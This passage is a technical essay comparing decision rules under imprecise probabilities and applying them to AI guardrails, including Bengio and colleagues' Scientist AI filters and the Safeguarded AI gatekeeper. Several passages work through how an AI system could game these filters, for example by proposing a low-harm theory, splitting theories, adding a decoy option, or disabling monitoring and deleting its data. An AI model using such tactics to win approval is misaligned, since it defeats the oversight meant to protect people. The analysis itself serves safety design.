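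For a filter that compares one proposal with one default, interval dominance needs three programmes where maximality needs two, and it gives less definite answers when the default is risky. It is convenient for longer lists of options because a filter can compute each option's range separately and store it, so a new option requires only two more programmes. But computing the ranges separately also means that the rule doesn't account for a surge that affects both options.

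Troffaes suggests using interval dominance as a first filter before applying maximality or E-admissibility. The filter keeps every option that either rule would keep, because both rules are stricter than interval dominance. Maximality then still removes every option that is not maximal, because each one is beaten by a maximal option that the filter has kept.

Whether the sieve saves time depends on the method that follows it. Nakharutai and colleagues generated random problems with 16, 64 and 256 options, controlling how many options each rule would keep, and ran each kind of problem 100 times. The sieve sped up a method by Jansen and colleagues that solves one large programme per option, since a shorter list makes every programme smaller. It slowed down both methods that compare options in pairs, which were already about ten times as fast. They are fast partly because they need only the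 sign of a difference in expected utility, so the solver can stop as soon as its bounds rule out one sign.

*Improving and benchmarking of algorithms for Γ-maximin, Γ-maximax and interval dominance* (2021), by the same three authors, also applies early stopping to interval dominance. The solver stops once it has determined whether an option's upper expected utility reaches the Γ-maximin value. This method was faster than the standard algorithm when the credal set had no more bounds than there were options and outcomes, but not when it had many more. Any saving is also harder to keep over a sequence of choices, because solving the last choice first and working backwards is valid for maximality and E-admissibility but not for interval dominance, as Huntley and Troffaes show in *Normal Form Backward Induction for Decision Trees with Coherent Lower Previsions* (2011).

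## The rules behind Scientist AI guardrails

Unlike a credal set, a Bayesian posterior gives each theory a weight. In three papers published between 2024 and 2026, Bengio and his co-authors proposed several guardrails based on these weights. The guardrails differ in which harm probability they compare with the caution threshold *C*: the average over all theories, the highest among the plausible theories, or the one given by a single selected theory. The papers do not describe these guardrails in terms of Γ-maximin or maximality, so the classifications below are an interpretation of their formulas.

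### The four guardrails of 2024

Let *w*ᵢ be the posterior weight of theory *i* after the observations so far, and let *h*ᵢ be the probability of harm that theory *i* assigns to the proposed action. Bengio and colleagues tested four guardrails in 2024, two of them named after numbered propositions in their paper. Each guardrail rejects an action when the value it computes is above the threshold *C*.

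- The posterior predictive guardrail uses the weighted average, the sum of *w*ᵢ*h*ᵢ over all theories.
- The Proposition 4.5 guardrail uses the largest *h*ᵢ within a set of plausible theories.
- The Proposition 3.3 guardrail uses *h*ⱼ, where *j* is the theory with the largest product *w*ⱼ*h*ⱼ.
- The "cheating" guardrail uses the harm probability under the true theory, which only the designer of an experiment can know.

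The posterior predictive guardrail is the threshold rule, except that an action passes if its harm probability exactly equals *C*. The cheating guardrail applies the same rule to the correct distribution, so it serves as a benchmark for a filter with no remaining uncertainty about which theory is true.

The Proposition 4.5 guardrail limits the upper probability of harm. Its credal set consists of the plausible theories and all their mixtures, and no mixture can give a higher harm probability than the most pessimistic theory in it. The guardrail therefore agrees with Γ-maximin on whether to allow a single action if the default is worth 0 and *C* equals *b* / (*b* + *L*). If several actions pass, the AI system chooses among them by its own criterion, so the system as a whole need not follow Γ-maximin.

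The plausible set depends on a parameter α between 0 and 1. The filter ranks the theories from the heaviest to the lightest and keeps the *n*th theory if

*w*ₙ ≥ α(*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ).

A theory stays in the set only if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all heavier theories. With α = 1, only the heaviest theory remains, and lowering α admits more. The set is finite for every α above zero, even if there are infinitely many candidate theories.

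### A worst case that is laxer than the average

Suppose a software agent proposes to move a company's database to a new server, and harm again means lost customer data. The filter considers four theories: that the move will go like earlier ones, that heavy traffic will overload the new server, that the latest backup is incomplete, and that another program is still writing to the old database.

| Theory | Posterior weight | Harm probability | Weight × harm probability | Weight as a fraction of itself plus all heavier theories |
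|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary move | 0.60 | 0.002 | 0.0012 | 1 |
| Overload | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0.294 |
| Incomplete backup | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.0200 | 0.105 |
| Hidden dependency | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.0250 | 0.05 |

The plausible set contains the theories whose number in the last column is at least α. With *C* = 0.02, which corresponds to a loss 49 times as large as the benefit, the guardrails give these verdicts:

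| Guardrail | Theories that determine the verdict | Harm probability | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior predictive | all four, weighted | 0.0487 | veto |
| Proposition 4.5, α = 0.25 | ordinary move, overload | 0.01 | permit |
| Proposition 4.5, α = 0.1 | the same two and incomplete backup | 0.2 | veto |
| Proposition 4.5, α = 0.01 | all four | 0.5 | veto |
| Proposition 3.3 | hidden dependency | 0.5 | veto |

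With α = 0.25, a worst-case guardrail permits an action that a guardrail using the posterior average would veto. The highest harm probability among all the theories is never below their average, but the highest among the theories that pass the filter can be. Here the two excluded theories contribute 0.045 of the average of 0.0487. If the posterior is right, the benefit is 1 and the loss is 49, then the action has an expected utility of 1 − 50 × 0.0487, or about −1.4.

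The choice of α also determines how the guardrail compares with rules that can leave a case undecided. With α = 0.1, the harm probabilities in the set run from 0.002 to 0.2. This interval contains *C*, so E-admissibility and maximality would keep both the move and the default. The guardrail vetoes the move, in effect treating an undecided case as grounds for a veto.

When the default is worth 0, adding a theory to the plausible set cannot turn Γ-maximin's veto into a permission as long as the existing members stay, as they do when human modellers choose the set. Existing members may not stay when theories are ranked by weight, because whether a theory is included then depends on the weights of the others. Suppose someone proposes a fifth theory, also with a harm probability of 0.002, that fits the data well enough to take a tenth of the posterior weight. The weight of the incomplete-backup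 theory drops to 0.09, which is 0.094 of the combined weight of itself and the heavier theories. This is below α = 0.1, so the theory leaves the set, the highest remaining harm probability is 0.01, and the guardrail permits the move. The posterior predictive guardrail would still veto it, because the average harm probability is 0.044. An AI system seeking permission could therefore gain by finding a theory that predicts little harm and fits the data.

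The result also depends on how the modelling language divides up the possibilities. If it splits the incomplete-backup theory into five variants, each with a weight of 0.02 and the same harm probability, no variant qualifies at α = 0.1. The guardrail then permits the move, even though the probability the filter assigns to an incomplete backup and the average harm probability are unchanged.

### What α must be for the guarantee to hold

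The case for the Proposition 4.5 guardrail rests on a guarantee about the true theory, the one that generates the data. Suppose the filter considers this theory and gives it prior weight π. Misleading early data can lower its posterior weight, but Bengio and colleagues show that the reciprocal of that weight does not rise on average. By an inequality they credit to Jean Ville, the probability that the posterior weight ever falls below δπ is therefore at most δ, for any δ the designer chooses.

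If α is below δπ, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory stays in the plausible set at every step. As long as it does, the highest harm probability assigned by any theory in the set is at least as high as the true harm probability. The result does not require independent observations, so it covers an agent whose own actions determine what it observes.

If the four theories in the example began with equal prior weights of 0.25, a 95% guarantee would need α below 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.0125. All four theories would then be in the set, and the guardrail would veto the move. With α = 0.1, the guarantee holds with probability below 60%. With α = 0.25, there is no guarantee, because δ would have to exceed 1. The lenient verdict in the table therefore came from a value of α that the theorem does not support.

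Even a value of α that satisfies the theorem can leave the worst case laxer than the average if there are many theories. Suppose the guardrail uses a hundred theories with equal priors, δ = 0.05 and α = 0.0004. After the data, eighty of them have a posterior weight of 0.00035 each, and harm is certain under all eighty. Their weights are below α, so the set excludes them. If the other twenty put the harm probability at 0.001, the guardrail permits the action, although the average is about 0.029, which exceeds *C* = 0.02. With equal priors, the average can exceed the worst case in the set by at most δ, because each excluded theory weighs less than α and the excluded theories together weigh less than δ. A designer who wants the guardrail to be about as strict as the average therefore needs a δ well below *C*.

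Nobody knows the prior weight of the true theory in advance, and it may be tiny. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed a prior that halves a theory's weight with each extra bit in its description. If the true theory takes ten more bits to describe than the designer assumed, the same guarantee requires an α 1,024 times smaller.

The 2024 paper also gives a weaker bound that does not need the plausible set. It divides the largest product of posterior weight and harm probability by δπ. In the example, with δ = 0.05 and π = 0.25, this is 0.025 / 0.0125 = 2. Because no probability exceeds 1, the bound is useless here, and the paper acknowledges that this can happen. The plausible set gives a better bound, but according to the paper it is probably much harder to approximate than the posterior alone.

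### The theory that harm would make most probable

The Proposition 3.3 guardrail fits none of the standard rules. It uses a single theory, selected separately for each action. By Bayes's theorem, a theory's weight after harm has occurred is proportional to *w*ᵢ*h*ᵢ, so the guardrail selects the theory that would be most probable if the action did harm. In the example, the hidden-dependency theory would have a weight of 0.51 after a loss of data, and the incomplete-backup theory 0.41. The guardrail therefore uses the probability of harm under the hidden-dependency theory, which is 0.5.

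The bound is justified once the true theory has the largest posterior weight. The selected theory's product of weight and harm probability is at least as large as the true theory's, and its weight is no larger, so its harm probability must be at least as high. Under the conditions of the convergence result described earlier, the true theory almost surely gains the largest weight eventually and keeps it. But the proposition does not specify how much data this requires, so a designer cannot tell whether the bound already applies.

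Before that point, new evidence can move the guardrail's decision in the wrong direction. Suppose *C* is 0.05 in the database example. The selected harm probability is 0.5, so the guardrail vetoes the move. Then new information about the ordinary move raises its harm probability from 0.002 to 0.045 and leaves everything else unchanged. Its product becomes 0.6 × 0.045 = 0.027, the largest of the four, so the guardrail uses 0.045 and permits the move. The average rises from 0.0487 to 0.0745, so the posterior predictive guardrail switches from permitting the move to vetoing it. No threshold rule or Γ-maximin rule with a fixed set of theories and a default worth 0 would permit an action because its expected outcome became worse under one of the theories.

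### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues compared the four guardrails in a simulated bandit, a game in which an agent repeatedly chooses among arms with unknown average rewards. Each of the ten arms has a list of ten zeros and ones that the agent can see. An arm's average reward is the number of positions where its list and a single hidden list of the same kind both contain a one. Each reward also includes random noise with a variance of 1. Each of the 1,024 possible hidden lists is a theory, and the agent starts with equal weights on all of them. It tends to choose the arms with the highest expected reward but sometimes tries others.

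Harm is an explosion, which ends the episode and happens when a reward exceeds a fixed level. This level is close to the best arm's expected average reward. An arm whose average reward is at the level explodes on half of its pulls, compared with about 16% for an arm one unit below it and about 2% for an arm two units below it. The most rewarding arms are therefore the most dangerous. This setup is meant to represent cases in which a user's goals, such as profit, conflict with safety.

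An episode lasts at most 25 steps and ends early if the guardrail rejects every arm. The experiment ran for 10,000 episodes and measured the average reward and the frequency of explosions, which the paper calls deaths, for several values of *C* and α.

| Guardrail | Deaths | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating | near zero for small *C*, frequent at *C* = 0.1 | the benchmark |
| Posterior predictive | zero for small *C*, frequent for larger *C* | generally lower than the benchmark |
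| Proposition 4.5, α near 1 | frequent, because it rarely rejects an arm | higher up to a point, then lower at *C* = 0.1 because episodes end early |
| Proposition 4.5, middling α | sometimes more than the posterior predictive, sometimes fewer | sometimes lower than the posterior predictive, sometimes higher |
| Proposition 4.5, α near 0 | few | low, because it rejects almost all arms |
| Proposition 3.3 | few, as with a small α | low |

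The deaths under the cheating guardrail at *C* = 0.1 result from repetition. If every pull carried a harm probability of 0.1, the probability of at least one explosion in 25 pulls would be 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 0.93. Knowing the true theory does not help if the per-step limit is too high for the length of the episode.

When α is small, the guardrail rejects almost every action even at larger values of *C*, because the bound tends to overstate harm. At intermediate values of α, the experiment gives no clear reason to prefer the worst case to the average.

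The experiments also measured how often the Proposition 4.5 bound is at least as high as the true harm probability, using an agent that chose arms uniformly at random for 10,000 episodes, without rejections or explosions. The proposition guarantees a frequency of at least 1 − α/π. With 1,024 equally weighted theories, π is about 0.001, so the guarantee is vacuous for any α above that. For larger values of α, the observed frequency was far above this guaranteed minimum.

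That overall frequency is misleading for a safety filter because the bound with large α was usually too low for arms with a true harm probability of 0.5. The high overall frequency came from the less dangerous arms. A plausible reason is that a theory based on little data predicts roughly average rewards for most arms, which exaggerates the danger of low-reward arms and understates the danger of the highest-reward ones. A designer should therefore check how often the bound fails on the actions the filter is meant to stop.

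The experiment was a favourable test in other respects, because the true theory was always on the list and the agent could update all 1,024 weights directly. Neither condition will hold for an agent that acts on the open internet.

### Overcaution, and why averaging is not always the answer

The first open problem in the 2024 paper is how to avoid underestimating harm without massively overestimating it. Some simple theories fit any amount of data yet treat harmless actions as harmful, and the paper leaves open whether anyone can limit how much this hampers the agent.

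For example, a theory might agree with the leading one about every past installation of a patch but predict that the next one will certainly destroy data. Both theories fit the record equally well, so the ratio of their weights stays at its prior value. If that ratio is 1 to 1,000, the theory adds about 0.001 to the average, and a filter with *C* = 0.01 can still permit the patch. A Proposition 4.5 guardrail with α = 0.0005 includes the theory and vetoes the patch. The veto also prevents the installation that would refute the theory, so waiting longer does not help. The paper suggests using a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour, which would supply the missing evidence without the agent taking the risk.

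Raising α would also solve this problem, but it would weaken protection in another case discussed in the paper. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when the monitoring system *records* harm. As long as the monitoring works, both make the same predictions, so data cannot separate them. The agent then proposes an action that disables the monitoring and deletes the data. The harm probability is 0.9 under the theory about actual harm and 0 under the theory about recorded harm. If their prior weights are 0.01 and 0.99, the average is 0.009, and a filter with *C* = 0.02 permits the action. A Proposition 4.5 guardrail with α = 0.005 uses 0.9 and vetoes it. If the recording fails once, the resulting observations favour the theory about recorded harm, so the filter has to stop the first instance of tampering.

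In both cases, an unlikely theory that the data cannot refute predicts serious harm. A filter that uses only posterior weight and harm probability cannot distinguish the far-fetched theory from the one that matters. Telling them apart requires some judgment about the content of the theories.

### The guardrail in the Scientist AI proposal

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues described the Scientist AI guardrail without formulas, and their wording allows more than one rule. The basic version compares the average over theories with a preset limit, which is the threshold rule. But the paper adds that the guardrail should also raise a warning if harm is plausible "under any reasonable interpretation of safety goals". This clause takes the worst case over interpretations of the safety goals.

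The step-by-step procedure is stricter still. Scientist AI first generates the plausible interpretations of a safety specification. It then estimates the probability that the output violates at least one of them, and rejects the output if this probability is above the threshold. Suppose the specification forbids "damage to customers" and there are three ways to read it:

| Reading of "damage to customers" | Weight | Probability that the action violates it |
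|---|---|---|
| Lost data | 0.7 | 0.004 |
| An outage of more than an hour | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Any interruption of service | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The weighted average is 0.0168, so a filter with *C* = 0.02 that averages over the readings permits the action. The highest probability under any single reading is 0.1. The probability of violating at least one reading is also 0.1 if every data loss and every outage counts as an interruption, and it could be as high as 0.124 if the three kinds of event never coincided. Either way, this exceeds *C*, so the stated procedure vetoes the action. The procedure is always at least as strict as a limit on the highest probability, because an action that violates any one reading violates at least one.

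The result is a mixed rule that averages over facts and takes a worst case, or something stricter, over meanings. There is a reasonable case for treating the two differently, because past migrations are evidence about whether a migration will lose data but do not reveal what the author of a specification meant by "damage". The same paper describes the Bayesian approach as estimating the expected probability of harm across interpretations, and claims that this can reject an action that is dangerous under only some of them. That is true if the weight of an alarming reading multiplied by its harm probability exceeds *C*. For example, when *C* is 0.02, a reading that treats the action as certain harm is enough if its weight is 0.03, but not if its weight is 0.01.

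Limited computing power is another reason to put a limit on the upper probability. A neural network can only approximate the posterior predictive probability, so the authors propose putting a confidence interval around the estimate and using a more conservative threshold when the interval is wide. If the estimate is 0.015 with an error of up to 0.01, the true posterior value could be 0.025, so a cautious filter with *C* = 0.02 vetoes the action. In effect, the filter applies a limit to the top of an interval, as Γ-maximin does against a default worth 0. But this interval reflects only the error in computing one number, so it shrinks with more computation even without new data.

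The interval cannot account for a theory that the system has never generated. The authors compare searching for theories to looking for mountains with only an altimeter, since nobody can be sure they have found them all. They propose including every existing human scientific theory as a candidate, so that the filter at least does not overlook a danger that people have already described.

The guardrail also rejects questions whose premises are impossible or extremely improbable. The probability of harm conditional on an event of probability zero is undefined, and any number from 0 to 1 would satisfy the training objective. Rejecting these questions matches Γ-maximin, which vetoes an action under complete ignorance.

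The short-term plan for Scientist AI fits the worst-case reading better than the long-term plan does. The short-term plan is to adapt existing language models to estimate probabilistic bounds on worst-case scenarios. The long-term plan, which uses the posterior predictive probability, is to train a new system from scratch.

### Harm compared with abstention

The 2026 guardrail of Bengio and colleagues, as mentioned earlier, limits the rise in the log-odds of harm, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), relative to abstaining. It takes both probabilities from the same trained predictor, *p*₁ if the system releases its answer to a query and *p*₀ if it abstains on that query and treats all other queries as before. The guardrail withholds the answer if the rise reaches a preset amount κ. (The paper calls this amount α, but it has nothing to do with the plausible set.) Solving for *p*₁ gives the condition for release:

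*p*₁ < e^κ *p*₀ / (1 + (e^κ − 1)*p*₀).

This is the threshold rule with a threshold that rises with the risk of abstaining. Both probabilities come from one distribution, an approximation to the Bayesian posterior, so the rule uses no credal set. A hazardous reading of a sentence in the query raises *p*₁ in proportion to that reading's weight. The paper recommends choosing κ conservatively to allow for errors in the approximation, which again adds a margin for computational error.

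The 2024 bound, Proposition 4.5, also concerns the harm probability under the true theory, whereas the 2026 argument uses the posterior as its standard of safety. The authors leave open whether the data contain enough information for the posterior to reflect the relevant dangers.

The new threshold differs from the one expected utility implies. If leaving the server unpatched loses the data with probability *p*₀, installing the patch has higher expected utility when *p*₁ is below 0.01 + 0.99*p*₀, by the same calculation as for the server with a security flaw. The table compares this threshold with that of a guardrail that withholds an answer once the odds of harm double.

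| Harm probability if the system abstains | Limit on *p*₁ with doubled odds | Limit on *p*₁ from expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.000002 | 0.010 |
| 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.011 |
| 0.01 | 0.0198 | 0.0199 |
| 0.04 | 0.077 | 0.0496 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.109 |

Under expected utility, the action can add about one percentage point of risk, whatever the risk of abstaining. The log-odds guardrail lets it multiply that risk, so the two rules agree only when the risk of abstaining is about 0.01. Below that level the guardrail is stricter, and above it the guardrail can permit actions that are worse than the default. On the server with the flaw, where *p*₀ is 0.04, the guardrail would permit a patch with a harm probability of 0.06, although the patch's expected utility is −5, compared with −3.96 for doing nothing.

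The table shows that Bengio and colleagues' rule becomes more permissive as the default becomes more dangerous. This is why it matters that they leave cases where abstaining is itself risky to a separate analysis.

Averaging harm probabilities across theories before comparing them can hide the harm that an action adds. Suppose a theory with a weight of 0.9 gives a harm probability of 0.2 whether or not the system answers. Another theory, with a weight of 0.1, gives 0.0001 without the answer and 0.1 with it. The averages are about 0.18 and 0.19, so the odds of harm rise by only 7% and the system releases the answer. Under the second theory alone, the odds rise more than a thousandfold. A guardrail that compared the odds under each theory and used the largest increase would withhold the answer. Maximizing expected utility with a benefit of 1 and a loss of 99 would also lead the system to withhold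 it.

The paper adds a second limit, *A*_safe, on how much the guarded system can raise the log-odds of harm over its whole deployment, compared with abstaining on every query. This applies the threshold rule to a policy instead of a single answer, and the paper leaves the limit's value to human judgment. Because many increases below κ can add up, the paper treats the system-wide limit as a separate condition that a developer has to check or assume for each deployment.

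## The rules behind the Safeguarded AI gatekeeper and infra-Bayesian agents

The Bayesian guardrails start with a weight for every theory. The gatekeeper that Dalrymple planned for Safeguarded AI would instead start with a model that assigns probabilities to some quantities and only lists possible values for others. Such a model directly defines a credal set, and the gatekeeper would check that the upper probability of harm over that set stays within a limit.

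### Quantities without probabilities

Dalrymple gives a mathematical reason for leaving some quantities open. Many spaces of possibilities have no natural probability measure, and some have no standard way to treat all possibilities as equally likely. ARIA's April 2024 call for proposals suggests credal sets as a baseline for combining both kinds of uncertainty. The call counts a system as correct only if the probability of harm stays within a socially accepted limit under every model in the set.

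Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, extend this to people. They doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and easy to inspect. They instead propose listing a set of possible behaviours for each person. The verifier, which checks the AI system against the specification, would have to cover every combination.

Suppose an AI controller will run part of a power grid during a storm that could bring down up to three transmission lines. The model assigns probabilities to equipment faults and to demand, but not to the number of lines lost. For each possible number, it gives one probability of a blackout. The last column shows each controller's gain on an ordinary day, in arbitrary units.

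| Controller | No line lost | One | Two | Three | Ordinary gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.000001 | 0.00002 | 0.00009 | 0.0004 | 10 |
| Cautious | 0.000005 | 0.00001 | 0.00005 | 0.00009 | 6 |
| Backup | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 0.00002 | 0.00002 | 3 |

The sample specification in the thesis uses a limit of 0.0001. Because the limit has to hold for every number of lost lines, the gatekeeper averages over the quantities that have probabilities, takes the maximum over those that do not, and compares the result with the limit. The fast controller fails because its blackout probability is 0.0004 if the storm brings down three lines, while the other two pass.

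The verdict depends on which quantities the modellers assign probabilities to. Suppose storm records put the chances of losing zero, one, two and three lines at 0.9, 0.08, 0.015 and 0.005. A model that used these numbers would give the fast controller a blackout probability of about 0.000006, well within the limit. Good records justify using the numbers for storms, but they are little help in estimating the chance that a saboteur cuts three lines. A developer who wants permission has a reason to assign probabilities wherever possible, so auditors need to check which quantities were given probabilities as carefully as they check the numbers.

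The guarantee also covers only what the model includes. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a model that has a small chance of being wrong at each step. If that chance is one in a million, the probability that the model holds throughout 1,000 steps is about 0.999. The remaining 0.001 is ten times the limit on harm, so for a long task the quality of the model can matter more than the strength of the proof.

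### What an adversarial search can establish

An adversarial search looks for the values of the open quantities that make harm most probable. If there are only four values, a computer can try them all. But if the storm can bring down any three of the grid's 300 lines, there are about 4.5 million combinations, and each needs its own probability calculation. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* ranks verification methods by level, and the 2024 thesis aims for levels 7 to 9.

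At level 7, the verifier combines the search with approximate probabilistic reasoning. If the search finds three lines whose loss gives a blackout probability of 0.0004, the gatekeeper has good grounds for a veto. If it tries 100,000 combinations and finds nothing above 0.00009, one of the millions it has not tried may still have a higher probability. The result may therefore underestimate the upper probability, and a gatekeeper that treats it as exact applies its limit to only part of the model's credal set.

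Level 8 adds a known margin of error after a finite amount of computation. If the estimate for a combination is 0.00006 and the method guarantees an error of at most 0.00003, a cautious gatekeeper uses the upper bound of 0.00009 and passes the controller. The thesis describes this level in terms of the accuracy of probability estimates, so the search across combinations still needs its own guarantee.

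At level 9, the verifier computes a sound upper bound, which cannot be below the true value in the model, and supplies a certificate that a much simpler program can check. The AI system that searches for the proof need not be trusted, because the checker would reject a false proof. However, a sound bound can be far above the true value. If the best provable bound for the cautious controller is 0.0002, the gatekeeper rejects it even though its true upper probability is 0.00009.

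Level 7 can therefore permit a policy that the full credal set would rule out, while level 9 can only err by vetoing too much, provided the model is right. A later version of the 2024 thesis widened the programme's scope beyond sound bounds to include estimates that become correct only with unlimited computation, as long as they include adversarial training.

### Choosing among the policies that pass

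Among the policies within the limit, Dalrymple wants those that perform well in typical situations. In the storm example, this favours the cautious controller, which gains 6 on an ordinary day, over the backup, which gains 3.

Γ-maximin can lead to a different choice. Suppose a blackout reduces utility by 50,000 units and a storm doesn't change any controller's gain. The lower expected utility is about −10 for the fast controller, 1.5 for the cautious one and 2 for the backup, so Γ-maximin selects the backup. The thesis excludes policies based on the worst case, then chooses among the rest based on ordinary conditions. Judging which conditions are ordinary requires a single distribution, so the scheme combines imprecise probabilities for harm with precise ones for performance.

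The call for proposals describes a backup policy that can certifiably keep the system safe, starting from any state the AI's policy could reach within a short time. A runtime check can then compute, for example, every state the AI could put the grid in within the next minute, and test whether the backup could take over safely from each one. The AI stays in control if the test passes; otherwise the backup takes over immediately, while its guarantee still applies.

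Dalrymple expects the backup's guarantee to hold in a wider range of situations than the main policy's, though not in all of them. If the backup also exceeds the limit, every option fails the limit, so it can't be used to choose between them.

Probabilistic shielding, another method in the thesis, uses the verifier during training. The learning system never considers actions that the verifier would reject, so it wastes less time on them. The thesis cites *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) by Nils Jansen, Bettina Könighofer and colleagues, which uses a relative threshold. For each available action *a*, the shield computes *h*(*a*), the lowest harm probability that the system can still achieve after taking *a*. It permits *a* if

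δ × *h*(*a*) ≤ the smallest *h* among the available actions,

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. With δ = 1, only the safest actions pass, and with δ = 0, all actions do. With δ = 0.5, an action may carry up to twice the harm probability of the safest one. If the safest action has a harm probability of 0.00002, the shield permits actions up to 0.00004. If the safest has 0.3, it permits actions up to 0.6.

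The relative threshold described earlier compares the probabilities of *avoiding* harm, which makes it far weaker than a shield when harms are rare. Suppose the safest action does harm with probability 0.001. A threshold that requires 60% of the best avoidance probability permits an action with a harm probability of 0.4, because its avoidance probability of 0.6 is just above 0.6 × 0.999. A shield with δ = 0.6 permits harm probabilities only up to about 0.0017. A shield always permits at least one action, but it tolerates more risk as the safest action becomes more dangerous.

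### Harm that doing nothing would have avoided

The sample specification in the thesis limits the probability of a particular event, which involves a comparison with doing nothing. Let ω be one complete resolution of the unknowns, covering the weather, equipment faults and everything else that the model leaves uncertain. The model runs ω twice, once with the AI controller active and once with the controller doing nothing. Dalrymple requires that

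P(under ω, someone comes to harm with the AI who would not have with the AI doing nothing) < 10⁻⁴.

This resembles maximality because both options face the same conditions, so the clause avoids the mistake that interval dominance made on the power grid.

Unlike maximality, however, the clause depends on whether the options' harms occur in the same resolutions. Maximality compares expected utilities under each distribution, so it needs only the harm probability of each option. Suppose someone has a 0.01 probability of injury whether the AI acts or does nothing. The clause's result can still depend on whether the injuries occur in the same resolutions.

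| How the injuries are related | Probability in the clause |
|---|---|
| The same people suffer the same injuries either way | 0 |
| The injuries are independent | 0.0099 |
| The injuries never occur under the same ω | 0.01 |

If acting has some benefit, maximality permits it in all three rows, while the clause permits it only in the first. No experiment can directly show which row is correct, because in any one situation the AI either acts or does nothing. If the modellers leave the relationship open, the upper probability of the event is 0.01 and the gatekeeper vetoes the action, even though both injury probabilities are known exactly.

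The clause also makes no allowance for harm that the AI prevents. The server with a security flaw loses its data with probability 0.04 if nobody installs the patch. Suppose the patch closes the flaw but destroys data with probability 0.03 through an independent clash with the backup routine. Maximality permits the patch, because the patch lowers the chance of data loss from 0.04 to 0.03. But the clause limits the probability that the patch destroys data that would otherwise have been safe, which is 0.03 × 0.96 = 0.0288. The clause would therefore veto the patch even if its limit were raised from 0.0001 to the patch's threshold of 0.01.

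If every case of harm under inaction is also a case of harm under action, the probability in the clause is *p*₁ − *p*₀, where *p*₁ is the probability of harm if the AI acts and *p*₀ the probability if it does nothing. With the patch's utilities, maximality permits acting if *p*₁ − *p*₀ < 0.01(1 − *p*₀) under every distribution. A clause with a limit of 0.01 gives almost the same verdicts when *p*₀ is small, if maximality's undecided cases count as vetoes. If acting would prevent some of the harm that occurs under inaction, the clause is stricter, because the probability that the AI adds harm is never less than *p*₁ − *p*₀. The clause thus compares options as maximality does but applies its limit as Γ-maximin does.

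### Weighted regret

Next to the harm clause, the 2024 thesis refers to minimax weighted expected regret, a decision rule by Joseph Halpern and Samantha Leung (2012) that weights the distributions in a credal set without averaging over them. The thesis also lists regret calculations among the operations a specification language should support, but it does not adopt the rule as the gatekeeper's test.

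The rule measures regret separately in each outcome, as the gap between the best available utility and the option's own. Each distribution *P* has a weight *w*_*P* between 0 and 1, and the heaviest distribution has weight 1. For each option *f*, the rule computes

*R*(*f*) = max over *P* of *w*_*P* × Σ_*s* *P*(*s*) × [max over *g* of *u*(*g*, *s*) − *u*(*f*, *s*)],

where *s* ranges over outcomes and *g* over the available options. It then chooses the option with the smallest *R*.

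Installing the patch has a regret of 99 if it destroys data and 0 otherwise. Leaving the server alone has a regret of 1 if the patch would have worked and 0 otherwise. The theory with harm probability 0.002 has a weight of 1, and the theory with 0.03 has a weight of *w*.

| Harm probability | Weight | Weighted regret of installing | Weighted regret of leaving the server alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 1 | 0.198 | 0.998 |
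| 0.03 | *w* | 2.97*w* | 0.97*w* |

Leaving the server alone has a maximum of 0.998 whatever *w* is. Installing has a smaller maximum if 2.97*w* is below 0.998, so the rule permits the patch when *w* is below about 0.336. It therefore permits the patch with the committee's six votes to one, which make *w* 1/6, but vetoes it with equal weights, as Γ-maximin does.

After each observation, Halpern and Leung multiply each distribution's weight by the probability that distribution gave to the observation, then rescale the weights so that the largest is 1. If both theories start with weight 1, the alarming theory's weight drops below 0.336 after 39 harmless installations, and the rule permits the patch. The rule thus avoids the belief inertia described earlier.

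Like E-admissibility, the rule lets an agent get one option approved by adding another, because regret depends on what else is available. In the equal-weight case, the rule vetoes the patch. The agent then adds a reckless proposal that gains 201 if the patch would have been harmless and loses 100,000 if not. The maximum regret is now about 3,000 for the reckless proposal, 200.6 for leaving the server alone and 199.8 for installing the patch, so the rule rejects the reckless proposal and approves the patch. Here too, comparing each proposal only with the default prevents this.

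### The programme since late 2025

The shift towards modelling and verification tools began in late 2025. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains why he stopped selecting a team to develop specialised machine learning. He thought it more likely than not that no applicant would succeed, and he expected general-purpose models to acquire many of the necessary abilities soon anyway. Under Ammann's revised thesis, the £18 million set aside for that work goes to the tools instead.

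ARIA also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems such as supply chains. According to its programme page, those projects were meant to demonstrate a way of deploying AI with far less risk than a general-purpose chat interface. On the same page, ARIA attributes the change to the rapid progress of AI, which it says disproved the hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk models openly available. The programme now funds eight projects, worth £22 million, that test whether AI can help prove the security of widely used software and hardware.

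The gatekeeper is therefore no longer the programme's central goal, although several of its parts remain. Ammann's examples of specifications still include a limit on harm relative to doing nothing. She also describes a possible application that combines a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller under one certificate. The new software projects use a simpler version of the same decision rule. A proof that a program is correct for every input covers every probability distribution over inputs, so it amounts to a limit of zero on the upper probability of error under complete ignorance about the inputs.

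### Infra-Bayesian agents

One of the mathematical structures that Dalrymple considers for world models comes from infra-Bayesianism, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel's theory of learning agents that are too small to contain a full description of their environment. An ordinary Bayesian agent has guarantees if the true environment is among its hypotheses, but that condition is unrealistic when the environment is more complex than the agent. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be a partial description, such as "the storm brings down at most three lines", that leaves everything else open. It corresponds to a set of distributions.

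In the simplest form of the theory, each policy π has a set *B*(π) of distributions over what could happen if the agent follows it. The agent chooses the policy with the highest value of

min over *P* in *B*(π) of E_*P*[*U*],

where *U* is the agent's utility. This is Γ-maximin applied to whole policies. If the partial description is true, the agent's expected utility is at least this minimum, whatever the open details turn out to be.

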